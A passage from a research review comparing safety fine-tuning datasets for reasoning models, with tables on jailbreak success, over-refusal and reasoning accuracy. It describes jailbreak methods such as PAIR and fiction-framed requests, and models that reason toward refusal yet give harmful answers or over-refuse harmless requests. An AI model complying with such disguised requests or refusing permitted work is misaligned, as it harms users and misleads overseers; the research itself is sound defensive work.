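| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% | −31.9 | −2.2 | −14.1 | −2.4 | −8.4 | −25.2 |
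| Qwen3-1.7B | 46.6% | −19.9 | +2.9 | −16.1 | 0.0 | −8.7 | −24.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.8% | −5.7 | +11.7 | −5.0 | −0.7 | −7.0 | −24.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | −7.8 | +12.9 | −7.6 | +1.2 | −5.8 | −20.4 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 67.0% | −0.5 | −6.0 | −3.8 | −0.5 | −7.1 | −11.1 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 57.9% | −12.5 | −7.4 | −8.0 | −0.4 | −16.2 | −18.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 52.0% | −30.1 | −7.6 | −37.9 | −2.3 | −26.9 | −27.1 |

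ThinkSafe lowered the average by at least 11 points on every model, and no other method was as consistent. It also beat SafeChain on all seven models, by 5 to 36 points. The two use the same requests, so most of that gap must come from the responses.

Fine-tuning on SafeChain made three of the four Qwen3 models less safe on average, mainly on plain requests. The harmful response rate on StrongREJECT rose by 6.4 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 21.4 at 1.7 billion, 32.9 at 4 billion and 34.5 at 8 billion (from 4.5% to 39.0%). On the R1-Distill models, it fell by 5 to 9 points.

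SafePath changed very little. Its largest effect on any model's average was 2.4 points.

In the original SafeKey paper, the method's extra training objectives made the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model safer. Here they made the same model less safe, with an average of 25.1% harmful responses, compared with 14.1% for STAR-1 alone. SafeKey was safer than STAR-1 on only three of the seven models.

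WildJailbreak is the only one of the three benchmarks made up of disguised requests, so its results matter most for protection against jailbreaks.

| Model | Base, WildJailbreak | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.8% | −16.5 | −3.2 | −2.2 | 0.0 | −0.1 | −14.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.1% | −15.4 | −7.3 | −4.5 | −1.8 | −2.3 | −21.9 |
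| Qwen3-4B | 43.0% | −6.8 | −3.4 | −7.9 | −0.6 | −10.1 | −35.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 38.4% | −10.3 | −1.9 | −9.1 | +1.1 | −9.6 | −31.0 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 51.6% | −1.1 | −4.6 | −1.9 | +0.3 | −3.9 | −11.1 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 53.2% | −3.0 | −7.3 | −4.4 | −0.5 | −7.4 | −17.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 49.7% | −17.1 | −7.3 | −32.1 | +0.5 | −18.9 | −28.6 |

STAR-1 gave little protection against disguised requests except on the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. SafeChain reduced harmful responses to these requests on all seven models, including those it made much less safe on plain requests. The difference may arise because half of SafeChain's harmful requests were originally disguised, whereas collecting jailbreaks was not a goal of STAR-1. Even with ThinkSafe, three of the models responded harmfully to more than a third of the disguised requests.

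Lee and colleagues also tested DirectRefusal, SafeChain and ThinkSafe on two larger Qwen3 models. The patterns persisted:

| Change in average harmful responses | Base | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 22.7% | −7.6 | +21.0 | −19.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.8% | −12.5 | +16.2 | −19.8 |

The ThinkSafe paper claims that the advantage of self-written data grows with model size, but this depends on the comparison. On the paper's four-part safety average, which includes over-refusal, ThinkSafe's lead over DirectRefusal peaks at 21.1 points on the 4-billion-parameter model and falls to 14.2 at 32 billion.

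### Over-refusal and reasoning

The next table gives the change in refusals of harmless XSTest requests.

| Model | Base | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2% | +78.4 | −5.2 | +17.2 | −0.8 | +13.2 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.2% | +60.4 | +0.4 | +9.6 | 0.0 | +7.6 | +0.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.8% | +31.2 | +1.2 | +6.0 | +0.8 | 0.0 | +2.0 |
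| Qwen3-8B | 0.4% | +37.2 | +0.8 | +6.4 | +0.8 | +8.4 | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 0.0% | +8.4 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.4 | +3.6 | +1.2 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 1.2% | +42.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 | −1.2 | +6.0 | −0.8 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 0.4% | +49.6 | +1.2 | +11.6 | 0.0 | +7.6 | +1.2 |

DirectRefusal made models safer, but they refused so many harmless requests that few developers would accept the trade-off. On Qwen3-0.6B, it led to the fewest harmful responses of the six methods, but the model also refused 83.6% of harmless requests. STAR-1 had a similar but much milder effect. SafeChain and ThinkSafe, which both include many harmless examples, barely changed over-refusal on most models.

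Reasoning is the average accuracy on AIME 2024, GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA, so here a positive number is an improvement.

| Model | Base | DirectRefusal | SafeChain | STAR-1 | SafePath | SafeKey | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 45.0% | −4.3 | −5.1 | −3.3 | −0.7 | −2.9 | −1.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 64.9% | −0.9 | −3.9 | +0.2 | −0.3 | −2.2 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.5% | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.1 | +1.4 | +1.4 | +2.7 |
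| Qwen3-8B | 76.1% | +1.9 | +2.6 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +2.8 | +2.3 |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | 53.8% | −0.9 | −0.2 | −1.6 | +0.9 | −1.9 | +3.5 |
| R1-Distill 7B | 69.2% | −1.5 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 | +0.4 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 67.7% | −4.7 | −3.6 | −3.2 | −1.3 | −4.8 | −0.1 |

The gains on Qwen3-8B look suspicious. Most of them come from GPQA, and without it the changes range from −0.4 to +1.0 points. The base model scored only 50.7% on GPQA, slightly below the smaller Qwen3-4B. All six trained versions scored between 57.8% and 61.2%, including the SafePath version, whose safety results hardly differed from the base model's. The base score was probably too low for some reason unrelated to safety training.

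ThinkSafe's 3.5-point gain on the smallest R1-Distill model is also weaker than it looks. It comes mostly from AIME's 30 problems.

### How the base model changes the result

The 7- and 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill models started with similar rates of harmful responses and were trained with identical settings. STAR-1 cut the average rate from 52.0% to 14.1% on the larger model but only from 57.9% to 49.9% on the smaller one. DirectRefusal, SafeKey and ThinkSafe also worked better on the larger model.

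In the study by Lee and colleagues, STAR-1 cut harmful responses, averaged over StrongREJECT and WildJailbreak, by 10 points on the 7-billion-parameter model, which is built on Qwen, and by 41 points on the larger model, which is built on Llama. Zhang, Chen and colleagues used much stronger adapter training and found reductions of about 37 points on both models, which is evidence against the Qwen-based model simply being harder to make safe. A comparison that uses one weak recipe throughout will therefore underrate STAR-1 on the 7-billion-parameter model.

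SafeChain's effect depends on the base model in a different way. Six of the nine models tested had harmful response rates between 3% and 64% on StrongREJECT before SafeChain training, and between 39% and 55% afterwards. (The other three, all under 2 billion parameters, ended higher.) Training made models that started above this range safer and those that started well below it less safe. A plausible explanation is that the models learned to respond like SafeChain's teacher, an R1-Distill model with safety problems of its own. The filter removed the teacher's harmful responses, but it couldn't remove a general habit of reasoning at length about how to help. Lee and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

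Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 differ widely in safety before further training, so SafeChain may not suit all of them. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026) measured two DeepSeek distillations with 8 billion parameters before any further safety training. On StrongREJECT, the one built on Llama gave unsafe answers to 47.0% of requests, and the one built on Qwen3 to 0.6%. On 500 harmful requests drawn from SafeChain, the rates were 42.8% and 20.2%. A model that already refuses almost every plain harmful request can improve little on StrongREJECT but could get much worse, so developers should measure a model's own starting rate instead of relying on its family name.

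The starting rate matters for ThinkSafe too. It lowered the rate by 20 to 25 points on each of the four main Qwen3 models, but this was 40% of the starting rate at 0.6 billion parameters and 78% at 8 billion. This fits the expectation that a method relying on the model to write its own refusals should work best when the model can already refuse well.

### Testing the ranking

Lee and colleagues rank methods by their four-part safety average, which can hide a trade-off, as it did for DirectRefusal on Qwen3-8B. The table below shows the number of models, out of seven, on which each method scores best under different measures. The last column compares only the three existing datasets with ordinary fine-tuning.

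| Measure | All six methods | Without ThinkSafe | DirectRefusal, SafeChain and STAR-1 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-part average | ThinkSafe 6, STAR-1 1 | STAR-1 4, SafeKey 3 | STAR-1 5, SafeChain 2 |
| Harmful responses, without XSTest | ThinkSafe 5, DirectRefusal 1, STAR-1 1 | DirectRefusal 3, SafeKey 3, STAR-1 1 | DirectRefusal 5, SafeChain 1, STAR-1 1 |
| WildJailbreak alone | ThinkSafe 5, DirectRefusal 1, STAR-1 1 | DirectRefusal 3, SafeKey 2, SafeChain 1, STAR-1 1 | DirectRefusal 3, SafeChain 2, STAR-1 2 |

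ThinkSafe keeps its lead in every version of the comparison. It also keeps its six wins on the four-part average when WildGuard replaces Llama-Guard-3 as the filter for its training data. It loses under all three measures only on the 8-billion-parameter R1-Distill. On that model, STAR-1 averaged 14.1% harmful responses and ThinkSafe 24.9%, but STAR-1 refused 12.0% of harmless requests and ThinkSafe only 1.6%. STAR-1 therefore does better there unless over-refusal gets more than about half of the weight.

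The ranking of the existing datasets is much less stable. Leaving over-refusal out of the score moves the lead from STAR-1 to DirectRefusal. Several wins are also tiny. For example, SafeChain beat STAR-1 by 0.05 points on the four-part average for the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model.

SafeChain did better than STAR-1 on WildJailbreak for four of the seven models, by 1.0 to 2.9 points. The reported percentages imply about 2,000 test requests, so chance could explain any one of these gaps. Still, the gaps are a reason not to choose STAR-1 for jailbreak protection based on its StrongREJECT results.

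SafePath came last on WildJailbreak for every model, but it also had the least training. When Lee and colleagues retrained it on Qwen3-8B with ThinkSafe's full set of requests, its harmful-response rate on WildJailbreak fell from 39.5% to 20.0%, below STAR-1's 29.3%. Its average over the three harm benchmarks fell to 14.7%. That would put it second to ThinkSafe on this model under all three measures. They ran this control only for SafePath, and STAR-1 and DirectRefusal might also have improved with more examples.

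### Other studies of SafeChain and STAR-1

Several other teams have compared models trained on SafeChain with models trained on STAR-1. The plain requests below come from StrongREJECT, except in the *STAR-S* rows, which average results on AdvBench and HEx-PHI. *STAR-S* reports the rate of safe responses, converted here to the rate of harmful ones.

| Study and model | Base, plain | SafeChain | STAR-1 | Base, WildJailbreak | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
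|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, R1-Distill 7B | 63.6% | −9.0 | −15.7 | 53.2% | −7.3 | −4.4 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, R1-Distill 7B | 50.2% | −1.3 | −47.3 | 56.0% | −12.0 | −26.0 |
| Lee and colleagues, R1-Distill 8B | 54.0% | −7.7 | −50.5 | 49.7% | −7.3 | −32.1 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, R1-Distill 8B | 44.7% | −15.9 | −44.7 | 48.4% | −5.6 | −30.0 |
| Zhang, Chen and colleagues, R1-Distill 14B | 41.2% | −16.3 | −40.6 | 44.4% | +0.8 | −26.0 |
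| *STAR-S*, R1-Distill 14B | 39.6% | −18.9 | −38.3 | 68.8% | −9.3 | −42.1 |
| *STAR-S*, Qwen3-14B | 6.4% | +17.1 | −5.9 | 56.6% | Unclear | −33.8 |

STAR-1 beat SafeChain on plain requests in every row. Yong and Bach also found that STAR-1 did better in a comparison based on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Harmful-response rates were 7.8% for STAR-1 and 22.3% for SafeChain on StrongREJECT, and 21.4% and 47.0% on WildJailbreak. STAR-1 also did much better in the earlier comparison by In and colleagues.

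The studies disagree more about disguised requests. STAR-1 clearly led on WildJailbreak wherever the results are usable, except in the study by Lee and colleagues. Zhang, Chen and colleagues removed the disguised requests from SafeChain, which may explain part of STAR-1's lead in their study. But *STAR-S* shows a similar lead on the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model. Weak adapter training probably explains why STAR-1 did poorly on WildJailbreak in the seven-model comparison, at least on the 7-billion-parameter model.

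The order is reversed for over-refusal. All seven models in the main comparison, and all three tested by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, refused fewer harmless requests after fine-tuning on SafeChain than on STAR-1. The 14-billion-parameter model tested by Zhang, Chen and colleagues fully answered 99.6% of harmless XSTest requests after SafeChain and 94.0% after STAR-1.

*STAR-S* also provides independent evidence that SafeChain makes Qwen3 models less safe. It used a different judge, MD-Judge, and different harmful requests, and found that SafeChain raised Qwen3-14B's rate of harmful responses to plain requests from 6.4% to 23.4%. The paper's statement that every method improved safety is therefore wrong for this case.

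Two of the paper's SafeChain averages don't match the individual scores it reports. For Qwen3-14B, it lists 97.9% safe responses on WildJailbreak, but its average over six jailbreak benchmarks is only possible if that score was about 40%. A score that low would mean slightly more harmful responses than before training, as Lee and colleagues found on the same model. For the R1-Distill model, the paper gives SafeChain an average of 58.1% safe responses, ahead of STAR-1's 56.6%, but the six individual scores average 55.2%, which puts SafeChain behind.

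The same experiments suggest that the seven-model comparison left out a strong competitor, RealSafe-R1. Training on data generated with RealSafe-R1's prompts reduced harmful responses across the six jailbreak benchmarks from 78.1% to 15.8% on the R1-Distill model and from 79.2% to 13.8% on Qwen3-14B. With STAR-1, they fell only to 43.4% and 37.6%. But RealSafe-R1 had high over-refusal in its own paper, which is a reason for caution.

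SafePath's ranking is the least certain. Fu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model on harmful goals split into fragments, which the model had to piece together from a long text. Unsafe responses fell from 65.8% to 45% with STAR-1 and to 18% with SafePath, whereas Lee and colleagues found STAR-1 safer than SafePath on the same base model. The likely reason is that safety training had a much stronger effect on the model in Fu and colleagues' study, which also likely explains the two teams' different over-refusal rates.

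## What the reasoning in the training examples should contain

The datasets compared so far differ in both their requests and their responses, so comparing them can't show which kind of reasoning trace works best. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (Zhang, Loye and colleagues, 2026) came closer by drawing every harmful request from one pool and varying the responses. In its experiments, a few sentences of reasoning protected models about as well as long traces did, while training without reasoning often failed to protect them. Other studies mostly agree that a short, explicit check for harm is enough, but some of them question how much the reasoning affects whether a model refuses.

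### One pool of requests, six kinds of response

Zhang, Loye and colleagues combined 200 harmful questions from HarmBench with 20 handwritten jailbreak templates, which gave 4,000 disguised requests. They then collected six kinds of response:

- Default traces, which DeepSeek-R1 wrote without special instructions.
- RealSafe traces, which R1 wrote under the instruction used to make RealSafe-R1.
- Improved traces, which R1 wrote under a stricter instruction.
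- Short traces, in which GPT-4o considered the potential harm briefly before answering.
- Template traces, in which GPT-4o checked the request against eight fixed categories of harm.
- Empty traces, with no reasoning and the same one-sentence refusal every time.

The researchers removed unsafe responses with ReasoningShield, a classifier that checks reasoning traces as well as answers. They sampled 1,000 of each kind from the rest and added 100 harmless XSTest requests with answers from R1. They then fine-tuned the 7-, 8- and 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill models and Qwen3-14B on each set.

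The safety test used 50 harmful questions from the AdvBench benchmark in three conditions: unchanged, reworded by a persuasion attack, and reworded repeatedly by PAIR. Llama-Guard-3 judged the responses. The table averages the results over the four models. The reasoning score is the mean accuracy on MATH-500, AIME and LiveCodeBench.

| Training traces | Mean response length (tokens) | Attack success, unchanged | Attack success, persuasion | Attack success, PAIR | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning |
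|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | – | 36.5% | 64.0% | 76.0% | 2.0% | 64.8% |
| Default | 566 | 10.5% | 49.0% | 63.0% | 1.9% | 64.0% |
| RealSafe | 435 | 1.5% | 7.0% | 26.0% | 5.5% | 65.1% |
| Improved | 397 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 13.0% | 7.5% | 62.7% |
| Short | 155 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 13.5% | 6.9% | 63.7% |
| Template | 176 | 5.0% | 0.5% | 7.0% | 9.4% | 64.1% |
| Empty | 17 | 30.0% | 26.0% | 38.5% | 4.8% | 56.0% |

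With only 50 questions, a single response changes a model's rate by 2 points, so small differences mean little. The comparison also isn't fully controlled. The filter removed different responses from each set, so the remaining 1,000 requests differed between sets.

### Why copying safe responses fails

Default traces barely helped against PAIR. On Qwen3-14B, the attack succeeded 92% of the time before training and 90% after it, even though every response in the training set had passed a safety filter. To find out why, Zhang, Loye and colleagues read the traces and identified five risky patterns. Suppose the request about a flatmate's messages came disguised as a scene for a novel, with the model playing a detective. The patterns would look like this:

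| Pattern | What the model would write |
|---|---|
| Lack of safety awareness | It plans the scene and never mentions that the request could be harmful |
| Strong vacillation | It wonders whether to give the real method, since the scene is fiction |
| Weak vacillation | It rules out the method but considers refusing in the detective's voice, or writing the scene without it |
| Harmful additions | It explains why the request is dangerous and includes details that would help |
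| Inconsistency between reasoning and answer | It concludes that it should refuse, then gives the method anyway |

OpenAI's o3 labelled the traces for these patterns. Filtering made most of the patterns rarer, but the share of responses with weak vacillation rose from 33% to 66%. A safety classifier is unlikely to reject these responses because they contain nothing harmful. The researchers argue that training on them still teaches a model to comply with part of a jailbreak, and that the model may then comply more fully with a new one.

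They tested this on the 7-billion-parameter model with three training sets of 250 examples. Attacks succeeded 45% of the time after the model was trained on ordinary filtered responses. Excluding examples with any of the four patterns other than weak vacillation brought no improvement. Also excluding examples with weak vacillation cut attack success to 21%.

This large drop makes weak vacillation the most likely cause. But the researchers did not match the requests across the three sets. Vacillation over a persona can only happen when the jailbreak includes a request to adopt one, so the cleanest set may also have contained a different mix of jailbreaks.

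Only 6.6% of R1's original responses were free of all five patterns, so filtering would discard the other 93.4%. The improved instruction is meant to prevent the patterns instead. Under it, R1 must assess the risks first, keep harmful details out of the trace, and refuse immediately without looking for another way to help, even if the request is framed as fiction. It must then open its answer with "Sorry".

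Under PAIR, mean attack success was 63% with default traces and 13% with improved ones. Most of that reduction came from making R1 think about safety at all, since the simpler RealSafe instruction had already lowered the rate to 26%. The stricter rules then halved it, but they also lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's reasoning average from 47.2% to 41.9%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of reasoning as "largely unaffected".

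Zhang, Loye and colleagues also tested the STAR-1 and RealSafe-R1 models that the original teams had released. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, the PAIR attack succeeded 42% of the time against STAR-1, 8% against RealSafe-R1 and 12% against the model trained on improved traces. That last model refused 6.7% of harmless XSTest requests, while the other two refused more than a third. But it had an advantage on this test because its training set included 100 other XSTest requests.

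### Short, template and empty traces

The short and improved traces were almost equally effective. Across the four models, PAIR succeeded on 27 of 200 attempts after training on short traces and 26 after training on improved ones, even though the improved responses were more than twice as long. PAIR succeeded only 14 times after training on template traces, but these led to the most over-refusal.

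Different teachers wrote the short and improved traces, so length was not the only thing that changed. A further test on the 7-billion-parameter model helps here. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the short traces and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the improved ones, average attack success was 14.7% for both. With the original teachers it had been about 7% for both. Changing the teacher therefore mattered more than changing the length. (In other tests on this model, 1,000 safety examples were enough, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ worked best, and harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal.)

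The researchers compared examples of each kind and found that they share a basic structure, in which the model works out what the user wants, checks it against a policy and responds. The longer traces also include guesses about the user's motives, such as curiosity, but these rarely change the decision.

Long reasoning can also weaken refusals. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned three pretrained models on the same mathematics solutions, with or without long reasoning traces. Harmful responses increased much more with the traces, and the models tended to talk themselves into complying. Because the traces were about mathematics, this is only indirect evidence about safety data, but it gives no reason to make refusals longer than necessary.

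Removing the trace completely is riskier. The effects of empty traces varied widely between models:

| Model | Average attack success, base → empty traces | Largest loss on a reasoning test |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 7B | 63.3% → 63.3% | MATH-500, 93.0% → 90.8% |
| R1-Distill 8B | 60.0% → 34.7% | LiveCodeBench, 38.6% → 31.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 60.0% → 1.3% | LiveCodeBench, 63.9% → 25.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | 52.0% → 26.7% | MATH-500, 92.2% → 52.2% |

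Qwen3-14B became safer than with any other kind of trace but lost more than half of its coding score, though it still solved 93.6% of the MATH-500 problems. The 32-billion-parameter model instead became much worse at mathematics but no worse at coding. This uneven damage suggests that the training disrupted when the models reason, and perhaps for how long, more than it erased their knowledge, but nobody has tested this explanation.

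Lee and colleagues ran a similar experiment with ThinkSafe. They deleted the reasoning traces from the refusals and kept them in the responses to harmless requests. On the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, the four-part safety average rose from 29.5% to 44.4% (lower is better), no better than the base model's 43.7%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it rose from 19.1% to 33.7%. Both results agree with those of Zhang, Loye and colleagues, who used different requests and a different teacher.

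The smallest Qwen3 model, Qwen3-0.6B, was an exception. When the refusals in its training data had no reasoning traces, its safety average improved slightly, from 29.6% to 27.0% (lower is safer), though its reasoning accuracy fell from 44.0% to 42.0%. The paper's appendix calls the damage to Qwen3 models consistent, but this model's safety didn't get worse. Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy fell much further, from 77.2% to 57.8%. Lee and colleagues suspect that switching between thinking about harmless requests and not thinking about harmful ones destabilises the model's reasoning, but they didn't isolate this cause.

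A model can learn to refuse before it reasons, with the help of an extra training objective. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first trained low-rank adapters on about 5,000 harmful requests with immediate refusals and 3,000 harmless requests with full reasoning. For the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, this cut attack success on StrongREJECT from 66.0% to 11.2%, but on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak only from 64.4% to 53.6%. They then added an objective that trains the model's activations to predict, before any reasoning, whether a request should be refused, and attack success on WildJailbreak fell to 18.8%. The model's reasoning scores held up, but it refused 11.4% of a sample of ordinary instructions, up from 4.0% before training. Supervised fine-tuning alone on refusals without reasoning traces therefore seems to be a poor defence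 against disguised requests, but adding traces is not the only way to improve it.

### Giving a reason for the verdict

Even if a short trace is enough, the SInternal experiments suggest that a verdict of safe or unsafe alone is too little. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill model to judge its own answers with a written critique, a verdict, or both.

| Training text | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, Fortress |
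|---|---|---|---|
| Critique and verdict | 0.6% | 6.8% | 19.2% |
| Verdict only | 2.9% | 22.4% | 46.8% |
| Critique only | 7.3% | 7.6% | 18.8% |

The model did much worse on disguised requests without the critique, and worse mainly on plain requests without the verdict. Unlike in ordinary safety fine-tuning, the model trains only on judgments of answers, never on refusals. Still, these results are the most direct evidence that stating a reason matters.

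The reason for refusing may not need much analysis. To generate ThinkSafe's data, Lee and colleagues tried asking Qwen3-0.6B to evaluate a request's risks or examine its harmful intent before refusing. Training on the resulting responses made the model less safe than training on responses produced by a plain instruction to refuse. The researchers think the extra steps weakened the instruction.

### Drafting an answer before checking it

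Checking only the request can also fail, because a well-disguised request may seem harmless even when the answer to it would not. *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces ReSA, a dataset of 80,426 examples in which the model summarises the answer it would give, checks that summary against safety policies, and only then answers or refuses. For the novel about the flatmate, the summary would mention getting into her phone, which the model could then recognise as harmful.

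Most models refuse to write harmful summaries, so the researchers used an uncensored model to answer the harmful requests. They kept an example only if Llama-Guard-3 classified the harmful answer as unsafe. Qwen2.5-72B summarised the answers, and Llama 3.3 wrote the safety analyses. More than half of the dataset consists of harmless requests, many of them worded like jailbreaks.

The ReSA paper trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which had no earlier reasoning training. For Llama, average attack success on StrongREJECT requests fell from 49.9% to 9.5%, averaged over seven attacks and the unchanged requests. Training on WildJailbreak's 262,000 examples, which lack ReSA's check, reduced it only to 28.3%. The PAIR attack still succeeded 30.4% of the time after ReSA training. Llama also answered more harmless XSTest requests (97.2%, up from 93.6%), but its average on three general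 benchmarks fell by 2.1 points.

ReSA includes jailbreaks made with PAIR and two other attacks that were also used in the test, which could explain some of its lead. But a model trained on a version of ReSA with only 63,000 WildJailbreak requests beat the model trained on the full WildJailbreak set against several attacks, so the format of the responses must have helped.

Whether drafting an answer helps more than reasoning about the request is less clear. Cao and colleagues also trained a model with their own version of deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety policies without drafting an answer first. Averaged over two attacks, the attack success rate was 10.0% for that model and 6.7% for the ReSA model. Most of the protection seems to come from checking against a policy at all, and applying that check to a draft seems to add a modest gain. Dataset size also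 made little difference. Qwen2.5-7B gave safe responses 89% of the time after training on 500 ReSA examples and 94% after training on the full set.

The drawback is that the draft can itself be harmful. ReSA deliberately teaches models to write the kind of content that Zhang, Loye and colleagues classed as harmful additions, and developers can't hide the draft from users of an open-weight model. Supervised fine-tuning on the dataset alone doesn't solve this problem, but Cao and colleagues later made the drafts much safer by using reinforcement learning to reward safe drafts as well as safe answers.

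### Whether models use the reasoning

All of this assumes that a model's reasoning affects its decision. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, give reasons to doubt it. For Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, they trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would eventually refuse, using its internal activations at the first token of the reasoning trace. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the classifier ranked them correctly 84% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The first word itself was almost no help in predicting refusal, so the information was in the activations.

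They also cut traces off partway and sampled eight final responses from each cut. They measured disagreement among the responses as 4q(1 − q), where q is the share that are refusals. This is 0 when all eight refuse or none do, and 1 when they split evenly. When traces were cut after the first fifth, it averaged less than 0.2, which is about the value for a 95-to-5 split.

Between 15% and 34% of reasoning traces switched at least once between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final response. With thinking turned on, three of the four models complied with more harmful requests and refused fewer harmless ones, while GPT-OSS-20B did the reverse.

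These findings are stronger evidence against long deliberation than against a brief check, which could fit in the first fifth of a trace. The few switches that mattered nearly always moved the response in the direction the text suggested, so reasoning can affect the decision. But the results weaken one argument for explicit checks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that when a SInternal model's trace examined the safety of its own behaviour, the response was safe 99.2% of the time. If the model had already decided to refuse, that decision may have caused the check.

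Traces in the training data could still help even if the finished model deliberates very little. Learning to write a reason may change how the model represents a harmful request, which would fit the poor results with empty traces. Training might also shift the decision into the trace. After training on STAR-1 or with SafeKey, the first token predicted the outcome less well, by an average of 11 percentage points, but meaningful changes of direction did not become more common.

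A brief check is probably enough if it gives a reason specific to the request and reaches a clear decision, without debating whether the disguise makes the request acceptable. No study here shows that longer deliberation adds protection once those elements are present. But not every dataset with a brief check protects every model. R1-ACT fits the description well, yet compliance with harmful requests rose in three of the four models Ri and colleagues trained on it. STAR-1, which has longer traces, also raised GPT-OSS-20B's compliance from 26.5% to 71.7%, so brevity can't be the only cause. Other models wrote the traces in both datasets. ThinkSafe, which uses the model's own traces, lowered GPT-OSS-20B's compliance to 18.8%, although refusals of harmless requests rose from 44.9% to 52.3%.

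## Training data written by another model or by the model itself

Most safety datasets consist of text that another model or a researcher wrote. Several teams suspect that using other writers' text is why safety training damages reasoning. ThinkSafe, which led the seven-model comparison, has the model being trained write its own safety data. Self-written data seems to protect reasoning, but it's unclear how much of the benefit comes from the data matching the model's own style.

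### Measuring how unfamiliar a text is

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of every token in a response, including tokens that have nothing to do with safety. Training on a token the student already gave a 90% chance barely changes the weights, while one it gave a 1% chance changes them much more. A student trained on another model's traces therefore also learns that model's vocabulary and how it organises its reasoning, and these changes could affect how the student does mathematics. Xie and colleagues conjecture that this mismatch between the traces and the student's own writing causes the safety tax.

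KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over every possible output y.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical. Suppose a student starts its traces with "Okay" 80% of the time and "I" 20% of the time, and a teacher does the reverse. With natural logarithms, the KL divergence of the teacher from the student is 0.2 log(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 log(0.8/0.2) = 0.83. If the teacher instead starts with "Okay" 70% of the time and "I" 30% of the time, the divergence is 0.03.

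Nobody can add up all possible responses to a real request, so researchers often report perplexity. This needs only the probabilities that the student gives to the n tokens of an existing text:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)).

Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a perplexity of 1.4. If the last probability is 0.01 instead, the perplexity is 5.2.

Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B, before safety training, had a perplexity of 1.55 on the data it had written for ThinkSafe and 7.35 on STAR-1. These values correspond to typical token probabilities of about 65% and 14%. A mismatch in style may not explain the whole gap, because perplexity also depends on how varied the text is, and the researchers generated ThinkSafe's data with sampling settings that favour likely tokens.

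The gap also did not predict which dataset would harm this model's reasoning, since its average accuracy barely changed with either.

### How ThinkSafe works

ThinkSafe builds its dataset once, before any training. For the request about a flatmate's messages, the student's prompt would include an instruction stating that the request is harmful and that it should refuse. The student would write one response, and Llama-Guard-3 would check it. If the response passed, the student would then be trained to produce the same reasoning trace and answer from the request alone. Harmless requests go through the same steps without the instruction.

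The judge rejected less than 1% of Qwen3-8B's responses, compared with 13% of the 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model's responses to harmful requests and 11% of its responses to harmless ones.

The instruction can use simple wording. On Qwen3-0.6B, placing the instruction after the request worked about as well as placing it before. Reasoning accuracy stayed stable across the four versions the researchers tried, including two that had worse safety results.

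The theory behind ThinkSafe concerns the training data. For a given request, let p be the student's distribution of responses before training, α the chance that the filter accepts one of them, and p⁺ the distribution of the accepted ones. For any distribution r that contains only accepted responses,

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺).

The first term is the unavoidable divergence from the student caused by excluding rejected responses. It is 0.69 if the student passes the filter half the time and 4.6 if it passes once in a hundred attempts. The second term is the divergence caused by any other differences from the student, and it is zero only when r equals p⁺. The student's own accepted responses are therefore the closest to its original behaviour of all data that passes the filter.

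ThinkSafe's harmless examples meet this ideal. Its refusals may not, because the instruction can change which safe responses the student tends to write. If a share λ of the requests are harmful, then

teacher's divergence − ThinkSafe's divergence = (1 − λ)G_b + λ(G_h − H).

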